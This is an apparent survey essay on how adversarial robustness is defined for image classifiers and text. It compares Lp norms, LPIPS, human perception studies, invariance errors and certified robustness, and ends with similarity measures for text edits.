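Lp balls do have practical advantages. When an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) steps outside an L-infinity ball, it can return by clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original. This is cheap enough to repeat throughout training. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard, looks for model parameters θ that

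minimize the average over (x, y) of max loss(f_θ(x′), y), where the maximum covers all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label for x, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is.

Lp balls also let researchers certify some of a classifier's answers, which means proving that no change in the ball alters them. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies three pixel values by 2, −1 and 1, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Changing each value by at most 8 can lower the total by at most 8 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 32. A picture with a total of 40 will therefore remain a "cat", but one with a total of 20 might not. The largest possible drop is much harder to compute exactly for deep networks, so researchers often prove a looser bound.

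### Close images that look different, and distant ones that look alike

An Lp limit represents perceptual similarity only if it includes all the images that look similar to the reference and excludes those that do not. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that it does neither.

Shifting or rotating an image slightly can leave it looking similar but move it far from the original in pixel values. In two examples from earlier work, slightly shifting and rotating small pictures made a network mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 222 levels.

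Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 people in total, to find out whether images a small distance apart can look different. In each study, one group saw unaltered pictures, and another saw versions that fooled a neural network but were meant to look the same to people. A third group saw versions within a similar distance of the originals that were meant to fool both the network and people. Participants chose which of ten labels best fit each picture. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

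| Distance and pictures | Unaltered | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels, handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 1,530, small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 25.5, small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. For the photographs, a program searched for misleading images that also had a low SSIM score, meaning they looked less like the originals.

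The two limits for photographs were large. An L-infinity limit of 25.5 is about three times the common limit of 8, and even the pictures meant to look unchanged were harder to recognize. The researchers acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower limits. A preliminary observation in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) suggests that changes within a limit of 8 can sometimes alter what people see in small pictures. But naming an object is a lenient test, because people can name it correctly even when the picture has obviously changed.

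Replacing Lp with SSIM would not solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues show two pictures of different animals with an SSIM score of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it score only 0.77. An SSIM limit loose enough to allow the noisy copy would also allow the picture of the other animal.

### Comparing changes that people only just notice

Sen and colleagues tested several distances without having to choose a threshold for any of them. If a distance matches perception, all changes that people only just notice should be equally far from the original. The researchers altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat in ten ways each, from changing a single color value to changing every pixel. Participants strengthened each change until they could just see it. The researchers then divided the largest of the ten resulting distances by the smallest, which would give a ratio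 of 1 for a perfect distance.

| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of all changes) | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 143 | 96 | 90 |
| L3 | 18 | 12 | 11 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Features of a classifier's last hidden layer (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one set of pixel values into another. This version ignored where the pixels were.

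The largest ratios come from comparing very localized changes with widespread ones. Suppose a change of 100 levels to one value and a change of 10 levels to all 268,203 values are both just noticeable. The second change is about 27,000 times as large as the first in L1 and 52 times as large in L2, but only a tenth as large in L-infinity. The L-infinity distances differ by the smallest factor, but they are still unequal for two equally noticeable changes.

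An L-infinity limit of 8 levels can be both too strict and too loose. When the researchers altered a small rectangle in the middle of the cat photograph, a classifier called the cat a lynx once the change reached 20 levels, but people began to notice only at 35. The limit therefore excludes changes that fool the classifier and that people typically miss. It also allows visible changes, because people began to notice a standard adversarial change to the panda at 4 levels.

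The exact ratios are uncertain. Each participant decided what counted as just noticeable, and the researchers excluded 26 of the 68 participants for failing attention checks. In about half of the remaining answers for the single-value changes, participants reported seeing nothing even at full strength. The table omits these answers, and a second calculation that allowed for them gave ratios of 17 to 24 for L-infinity and 6 to 20 for L3. The researchers did not test LPIPS, and the features they tested come from a much later stage of a network than most of those LPIPS uses.

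### A limit based on LPIPS

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) begins with an ideal limit, under which the attacker may submit any image x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. Here d*(x, x′) is the true perceptual distance, or how different the two images appear to people, and ε* is the largest distance at which people cannot tell them apart. This threshold may depend on the image.

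No program can compute d*, so they replace it with a version of LPIPS:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of scaled features that a network produces for image x. They call the resulting limit the neural perceptual threat model. They leave out the weights that were fitted to human judgments in standard LPIPS, so that their method does not require such data. No human judgments therefore go into the distance itself, although the researchers later compared it with people's answers.

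Searching inside an LPIPS ball is harder than searching inside an Lp ball, because clipping pixel values does not bring an image back within the limit. One of their two attacks, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

maximize L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

L is the classifier's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the search ends outside the limit. If the image is still outside after five rounds, the program moves it back within the limit.

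The other attack, perceptual PGD, looks for the step that increases L most for a given change in LPIPS. That step is proportional to

(AᵀA)⁻¹ g,

where g is the direction in which L rises fastest and A lists how fast each feature changes with each pixel. AᵀA is the same kind of matrix that Berardino and colleagues used to find eigen-distortions. In the earlier two-pixel example, the model was three times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second. If both pixels affect L equally, this attack changes the second pixel nine times as much as the first. It therefore favors changes to which LPIPS is least sensitive, whether or not people are insensitive to them too.

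The researchers train a classifier using the formula for adversarial training, replacing the norm with the LPIPS distance. They generate the altered images with a faster version of the Lagrangian attack, though it sometimes exceeds the distance limit. The features used to compute the distance can come from AlexNet or from the classifier being trained. If they come from the classifier, the distance changes during training.

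### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their two attacks with five others: L-infinity, L2, changes to an image's JPEG encoding, small movements of pixels, and recoloring. They tested each at three strengths. Online workers saw the original and altered pictures for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same or different. The workers gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They called identical pictures different 4.1% of the time.

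The table gives results for the medium strengths. The last column shows how often each attack fooled a classifier trained to resist that same attack.

| Attack | Pairs called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity up to 4 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2 up to 1,200 | 12% | 59.0% |
| JPEG encoding | 16% | 25.2% |
| Moving pixels | 17% | 34.7% |
| Recoloring | 42% | 30.8% |
| Perceptual PGD | 9% | 68.6% |
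| Lagrangian perceptual attack | 27% | 98.4% |

The researchers describe the Lagrangian attack as imperceptible, but the 27% of pairs that people called different is well above the 4.1% for identical pairs. By the formula for yes-or-no questions given earlier, these two rates imply a d′ of about 1.1, slightly more than the 0.95 that corresponds to one JND. The conversion is rough because it pools many people and pictures. At the attack's lowest strength, people called 14% of the pairs different, and the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. At that strength it was about as visible as the medium L2 attack and more successful, although the two were tested on different classifiers.

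LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the changes. This correlation is between averages for each attack, so it is only weak evidence of how well LPIPS predicts what people will see in a particular picture.

### Accuracy against several attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested classifiers on ImageNet-100, a tenth of ImageNet's categories, with attacks at the medium strengths. The "all five" row gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier labeled correctly under all five attacks that don't use LPIPS.

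| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training | Training with LPIPS from AlexNet | Training with LPIPS from the classifier itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| L-infinity | 0.0 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| L2 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 37.7 |
| JPEG encoding | 0.0 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 53.0 |
| Moving pixels | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
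| Recoloring | 2.4 | 37.5 | 31.2 | 40.8 | 45.1 |
| All five | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 25.5 | 32.5 |
| Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Training with LPIPS helped mainly against attacks that move pixels or recolor the image. Against the other three attacks, it did no better than L2 training, and sometimes slightly worse. The researchers explain that similarly visible changes can have very different Lp sizes, so an Lp ball that covered all five attacks would have to be huge. The LPIPS sizes of such changes are much more alike.

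These results are from 2020 and do not show how robust today's classifiers are. Some newer defenses are still tested in Lp balls, so it is hard to tell whether they would do better against all five attacks. For example, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 48.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks for a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, compared with 46.7% for standard adversarial training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) instead aims to make failures less likely across the range of allowed changes, and gives up a little worst-case robustness to do so.

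### What the result means if LPIPS is wrong

The 32.5% figure does not depend on LPIPS being an accurate model of perception, because none of the five attacks uses LPIPS. The figure is evidence that training against one broad set of changes can help against kinds not used in training, but it does not show that the classifier resists every change people would not notice.

The attacks by Ghildyal and Liu showed that LPIPS can give a large distance to a tiny change. An LPIPS limit excludes such changes, so a classifier trained within that limit may never be trained on them, but a real attacker could still use them. LPIPS can also give a small distance to a visible change, so some of the Lagrangian attack's successes may be on pictures that plainly look different from the originals.

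A classifier's measured robustness to "imperceptible" changes can also depend heavily on which network LPIPS uses. The strongest attack reduced one classifier's accuracy to 2.4% when AlexNet's features defined the limit, and to 39.6% when the classifier's own features did. Laidlaw and colleagues had halved the limit in the second case, because AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large.

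Some researchers now report many measures instead of one. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nine in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* because they consider no single measure adequate. Six compare an altered picture with its original, two rate the altered picture alone, and one compares whole collections of pictures. If a new attack improves on an old one in all nine, it is probably less visible, but people may still notice it.

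Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define imperceptibility by human ratings instead. People rate how modified a picture looks, and an attack passes if

|average rating of altered pictures − average rating of real ones| ≤ Δ.

The researchers set the margin Δ at 0.2 and use an equivalence test. They tested three attacks that change colors and three that use image generators, with 346 participants, and all six attacks failed the test. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered pictures from only four of the six, so it could serve as a first check but not replace the participants. This definition depends on whether a picture looks altered on its own, which is closer to Gilmer and colleagues' non-suspicious input than to an undetectable change.

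### Small changes that influence people

Even changes that look like harmless noise can affect people's answers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial changes to images influenced how people classified them under time pressure. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found an effect even when people could look for as long as they liked.

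In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph. The researchers had changed one version to make neural networks see, for example, a cat, and the other to make them see a truck. Participants had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. The same pair produced different answers to the two questions, so participants were not simply choosing the more distorted picture.

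When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels, people chose the version that the networks favored 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This effect was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the change. A neural network not used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time. People still made relatively few mistakes when naming what was in a single altered picture, even with changes of up to 16 levels.

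Other evidence on whether people and networks respond alike is mixed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the labels machines would give to adversarial images, many of which were visibly strange. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and the available answers. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using subtle changes and asking two questions about the same pair of images, but the questions were odd, such as which of two omelets looks more like a cat.

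The changes in the study left people's labels for the images mostly intact but slightly shifted their comparisons between images. A rule that relies on human judgment therefore has to specify which question people are asked.

### Whether attackers need to go unnoticed

Even a perfect model of human perception might be the wrong limit on an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues examined several scenarios that researchers had used to justify small Lp balls, and found no compelling real attack that required undetectable changes. In the most common scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. The attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a spray intended to make the license plate unreadable in photographs.

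An attacker may not need to alter a picture. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier by lowering accuracy on such pictures. For example, the best LPIPS-trained classifier in the table above mislabels 27.4% of them, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary classifier.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this argument. He suggests weighing accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attacks are likely to occur. For those two classifiers, accuracy is equal when the share p of attacked pictures satisfies

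89.1(1 − p) = 72.6(1 − p) + 32.5p,

which gives p ≈ 34%. If attackers used the five attacks and all mistakes were equally costly, the LPIPS-trained classifier would be the better choice only if more than about a third of the pictures were attacked.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defense by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defense was designed for an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 levels, and no one had yet broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. The digits remained clear, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed six attempts to cause an error.

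The researchers expected the defense to fail, since it was not designed for such changes. Enlarging the ball would not have helped, because a ball large enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include images of other digits.

One reply is that the Lp ball was not meant to describe real attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If every image in a small ball has the same correct label as its center, researchers can test a model on many new images without asking people to label them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that some norms suit this purpose better than others. In one of his examples, a handwritten digit is closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself under L0, L1 and L2.

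A shared test also lets researchers check one another's claims, and by 2018 they had shown that 18 defenses were weaker than first reported. Researchers hoped that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to other kinds of change, but Gilmer and colleagues say this had not happened. The ImageNet-100 results show the same problem, since the classifier trained with L-infinity was right on 55.7% of pictures under L-infinity attacks but only 4.6% when an attacker moved pixels slightly.

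## Why a wrong distance makes a classifier ignore changes that matter

Training a classifier within a ball teaches it to ignore every change in the ball, including any that turn the picture into something else. Tramèr and colleagues treat this as an error in its own right. Let O(x) be the label that the oracle gives to image x, and start from an image that the model f labels correctly. A changed image x′ within the limit can then expose either of two errors:

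- a sensitivity error, when f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x)
- an invariance error, when f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Ordinary adversarial examples cause sensitivity errors. An invariance error also requires that people recognize the changed image as a specific different class, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

### Why no radius avoids both errors

In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, changing 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 turns it into a 5. Suppose that shifting the same 3 a little to one side changes 100 pixels. Measured by the number of changed pixels (the L0 distance), the 5 is at distance 20 from the original and the shifted 3 is at distance 100.

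A rule with a radius of 10 covers neither image, so a model can satisfy it and still classify the shifted 3 as an 8, which is a sensitivity error. A radius of 50 covers the 5 but not the shifted 3, so a model that satisfies the rule must classify the 5 as a 3, which is an invariance error. A radius of 100 covers the shifted 3 but still requires the wrong label for the 5. No radius works, because the distance ranks the 5 as closer to the original 3 than the shifted 3 is.

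The largest safe radius also differs from image to image. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label. A single ε for a whole dataset will be too large for some images unless it is below the smallest ε*(x). Photographs of small objects are especially vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, and the change had the same L2 size as random noise that people could not see.

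### A distance that gets every label right

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance d aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, every image x₁ with the same label as x and every image x₂ with a different label,

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

For an animal classifier, the right distance would have to place every dog picture closer to every other dog picture than to any cat picture. Building such a distance is provably as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

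Suppose d is an aligned distance for handwritten digits, and we have one correctly labeled example of each digit, z₀ to z₉. We classify a new image q by giving it the label of the nearest example. If q shows a 7, it has the same label as z₇, so the definition of an aligned distance gives d(q, z₇) < d(q, z) for each of the other nine examples z. The same argument works for every digit, so the distance and ten labeled examples make a perfect classifier.

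Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can set d(x, x′) = 0 when it gives both images the same label and d(x, x′) = 1 when it does not. This distance is aligned, since 0 is less than 1, but it doesn't help test other models. Requiring a model to give the same answer for every image at distance 0 from a correctly labeled reference is the same as requiring it to classify every image of that class correctly.

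The lemma concerns perfect agreement over all images, but many rules require less. A rule about unnoticed changes requires only that no image within ε of a chosen reference has a different label from it. The distance may still place two dogs far apart, and the rule does not yield a classifier, because most images are not within ε of any reference. Laidlaw and colleagues' ideal perceptual limit is such a rule. It should prevent nearly all invariance errors, but it would still permit sensitivity errors on visible but harmless changes, such as the shifted 3.

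The lemma also allows distances that are usually right. If a distance ranks any given one of the nine other examples closer than the correct one for at most 1% of new digits, the nearest-example classifier errs on at most 9% of them. Engineers can build classifiers that accurate, so they can build distances that accurate too. An attacker could still search for the images on which such a distance is wrong.

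### A correct proof about the wrong labels

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance errors on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers could resist large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then blended the original toward that digit as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

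Forty people labeled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

The researchers then tested a classifier that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, with a proof that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 63% of the automated images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) but only 12% of the handmade ones, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

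The gap between those two figures comes mostly from the attacks, because the person with the editor was better than the program at turning one digit into another. The classifier gave 96% of the automated images their original label, so it was wrong on almost exactly the images for which people had changed their answer.

The proof itself contains no mistake. It establishes that, for at least 87% of test images x with label y,

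f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4.

But y is the label of the original, so if x′ now shows a different digit, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies x′. The network's parameters don't determine what people see in x′, so no calculation on the network alone could have revealed the problem.

Simple arithmetic can show that a limit is too large. If each pixel can change by up to 0.5, an attacker could turn any digit into a uniform gray rectangle, since black pixels (0) and white pixels (1) can both move to 0.5. No classifier could be certified at that limit for both a 3 and a 5, because it would have to give the gray rectangle both labels. At a limit of 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

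### Classifiers that resist attacks by ignoring the digit

Tramèr and colleagues compared several classifiers on the altered digits for which people had settled on a new label. The table shows results for a limit of 0.3. ABS and Binary-ABS are two related designs by Schott and colleagues.

| Classifier | Keeps the original label under ordinary attacks | Agrees with people on changed digits |
|---|---|---|
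| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| Built to resist L0 changes | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Trained against L2 changes | 1% | 5% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Trained against L-infinity changes up to 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

These percentages are rough, because the automated attack at 0.3 changed people's answers on only 21 of 100 digits. Still, the two classifiers that best resisted ordinary attacks never detected that the digit had changed, and every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one.

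The researchers also trained a series of otherwise similar models to resist changes up to larger and larger limits. The larger the limit, the less often the model agreed with people on the changed digits. Resistance to ordinary attacks ended abruptly at the training limit. A model trained for changes of up to 0.3 classified 92% of digits correctly under attacks of size 0.3 and 7% at 0.4. The harmful invariance extended beyond the training limit, and a model trained for 0.2 did worse than the undefended model on digits changed by 0.3 or more.

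A classifier can ignore what makes a 3 a 3 and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a tidy dataset and survive large changes to the image, but have little to do with how people recognize a digit. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8.

They illustrate the effect with an invented task in which the true label z is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁ = z/2, defines the label. Another, x₂, equals z in 99% of the dataset but is almost unrelated to z in general. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can push x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, changing its sign, but can push x₂ only from 1 to 0.01. A classifier that looks only at the sign of x₂ therefore scores 99% under attack, judged by the original labels. But by changing x₁, the attacker can reverse the true label of every example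 without changing that classifier's answer. Training for robustness to changes of this size therefore favors a classifier that ignores x₁, the feature that defines the label.

If developers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried this with small rotations and shifts. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended model.

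### Attacks on CIFAR-10 that also mislead people

A limit of 0.4 is about 102 levels out of 255, far more than the usual limit of 8 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Even 8 levels can change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that was right on 73.71% of test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which was a record at the time. They looked at the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that it got wrong.

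Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of them, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a convincing picture of the wrong class.

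Assuming people would have labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs and predicted that classifier accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power.

The match between these two figures may be partly a coincidence. The human estimate comes from three members of the team, who rated attacks on a single network. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so attacks on a better classifier might produce more images that people also get wrong.

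*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to 75.28% without retraining. The method takes an already robust network, averages each internal feature over the training images, and replaces any value close to the average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could otherwise exploit. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the model still ranks first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, among 98 classifiers tested at a limit of 8 levels. It labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

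A higher score on this benchmark is not always an improvement. A classifier could get full marks on the attacked images in the 2024 study only by giving 727 of them labels that no longer fit. Without those images, Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier scores 79.49% instead of 73.71%. The leaderboard reports accuracy with and without an attack, but neither figure would show whether a new method had gained points by ignoring changes that people consider meaningful.

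### How much of image space a network calls a cat

The invariance errors discussed so far lie close to real images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examine how far a class extends through the rest of image space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's confidence passes 90%.

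They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th principal direction. Equal variances in three directions give 3. Variances of 9 and 1 in two directions give only 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one of them.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. For an ordinary network, the samples of a class varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of that class varied in about 10. Most of the samples looked like noise. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the researchers conclude that the network confidently accepts exponentially more images than people would. They call this exponential misalignment.

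A class that fills nearly all of image space is close to every image, which could explain why a tiny change can make a classifier label a dog "cat". Salvatore and colleagues calculate this distance for an ellipsoidal class. With pixel values from 0 to 1, each dimension that the class does not extend into adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. The squared distance is about 500 for a class that extends in few dimensions and about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072.

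Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had classes with fewer dimensions, but even in the most robust, classes had about 250. Samples looked like recognizable animals only for a handful of classes with especially few dimensions in the most robust networks.

This result is compatible with the MNIST results, where the classifiers that best resisted attacks ignored more changes, because the two studies examined different parts of the image space. Training against small changes can widen the region around each real image where the classifier's answer stays the same, while shrinking the class elsewhere. The noise images are also not invariance errors in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because people see no class in them.

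A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the figure of 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, and people would also recognize a cat in a drawing or under heavy noise. The set of images that people recognize as cats could therefore be larger, though hardly large enough to include most of the noise that networks classify as cats.

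### Weighing a change by its direction

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose an alternative to Lp norms called projected displacement, which depends on whether a change moves the image toward a different label. They call a direction u unsafe at x if going far enough from x in that direction changes the true label. For a change δ = x′ − x, the exact measure is

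d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u).

Here δ · u is how far the change δ goes in direction u, and g(x, u) is how far x can move in that direction before the label changes. If the label changes after 10 units, a change of 6 units along u scores 0.6 for that direction, and a change of any size at right angles to u scores 0.

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that any change that alters the label scores more than 1. A rule with a threshold of 1 therefore never requires a wrong answer, so a perfect classifier satisfies it. This prevents invariance errors, but it does not align the measure with the oracle, because some harmless changes also score more than 1.

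Suppose a straight boundary separates two classes and x is 1 unit above it. Moving 4 units parallel to the boundary doesn't change the label. But this move scores 2, because it goes 2.83 units along the 45-degree downward diagonal, which reaches the boundary after 1.41 units. Moving 1.5 units straight down does change the label but scores only 1.5. The harmless change gets the higher score, so a classifier that obeys the rule could still make sensitivity errors on it.

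The exact measure also requires the true label at every point along every direction, which is the same knowledge needed to solve the task. The practical version instead uses 50 representative labeled training photographs from each of the other classes. It treats the direction toward each photograph as unsafe and assumes that the label changes halfway there. The researchers call the halfway point a heuristic. If the measure used the full distance, a change could go nearly all the way to a picture of another class and still score below 1.

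The practical version of projected displacement was tested on ImageNet with 150 combinations of damage type and severity, including blur, noise and fog at different strengths. The label-altering changes were differences between two photographs from different classes. Based on average scores, a single threshold could exclude these changes and still allow most of the damage. DreamSim could do this too, but L-infinity could not. Unlike DreamSim, projected displacement needs only labeled images.

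With the halfway assumption and a threshold of 1, the practical version of the rule allows a change δ if δ · u is at most half the distance from x to each representative image. This holds exactly when the changed image is at least as close to x, in L2, as to any of those representatives. The rule therefore assumes that an image keeps its label as long as x is the nearest example, as in the nearest-neighbor classifier from the lemma's proof with L2 as the distance.

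This explains how the rule can allow heavy noise, since a noisy photograph is usually still closer to its original than to any other picture. It also means the rule keeps one of L2's main faults. If a pineapple replaces a small goldfinch in a photograph, the new image is very likely still closer to the goldfinch photograph than to any of the representatives, so the rule would require a classifier to keep calling it a goldfinch. The ImageNet test could not reveal this because it changed labels only by substituting a different photograph.

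## Deciding whether two texts ask for the same thing

Some changes to a photograph go unnoticed, but a reader who compares two versions of a text can see nearly every edit. Morris, Lifland and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The edits a reader can't see exploit how computers store characters. The catalog of edits Tran describes in *perturber* (2026) includes invisible zero-width spaces and Cyrillic letters that look the same as Latin ones.

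A rule about text has to specify when two versions mean the same thing or ask for the same thing, and the size of the edit is a poor guide to either. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" differ by one word and are opposite instructions. Even an edit that keeps the meaning can change the correct answer to a task. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" can change which category is correct.

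Researchers mostly compare texts in four ways: counting edits, comparing embeddings, testing for entailment in both directions, and asking a language model.

### Counting edits and shared words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted in characters or words. Word overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both texts combined.

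Changing the first word of "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "administer" reverses the instruction, but the edit distance is only one word and the overlap is 0.83 (10 of 12 distinct words shared). A faithful rewrite, "Anyone whose chest feels tight should not be given the trial medicine", has an edit distance of 12 words from the original and an overlap of only 0.10 (2 of 21). Any threshold loose enough to accept the rewrite will also accept the reversal, just as any ball that contained the shifted 3 also contained the 5.

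The example is typical. In test sentences from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for complete rewrites that kept the meaning. Edit distance is more useful for limiting misspellings or checking that a paraphrase is more than a copy.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes from a text. Encoders are trained so that related texts get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

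cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If both have length 1, the squared L2 distance between them is 2 − 2 cos(u, v). A minimum cosine of 0.96 is therefore the same as a maximum distance of 0.28, so a cosine threshold fits the general form of the rule.

A high cosine often reflects a shared topic or shared wording. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) used a popular encoder to compare "This movie is so good" with two altered versions. Changing "good" to "bad" gave a cosine of 0.90, and changing it to "tasty" gave 0.89. They suggest this happens because many encoders learn by predicting text from its context, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in the same contexts.

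Long sentences can make the problem worse. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about research grants differed only in the words "very well" and had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that some encoders place negated sentences closer to the original than lightly altered ones, although at least one separated the two kinds well.

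Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested whether encoding two texts separately makes it hard to tell if they mean the same thing. The test used pairs of sentences that share almost all their words, with the overlap balanced so that it gave no clue to the answer. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5. Typical encoders reached 0.55 to 0.65. Deng then had language models process both sentences together and trained a simple classifier on their internal state. The classifier reached 0.90 to 0.96 for Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, but stayed near 0.5 when it received two states that the model had computed separately.

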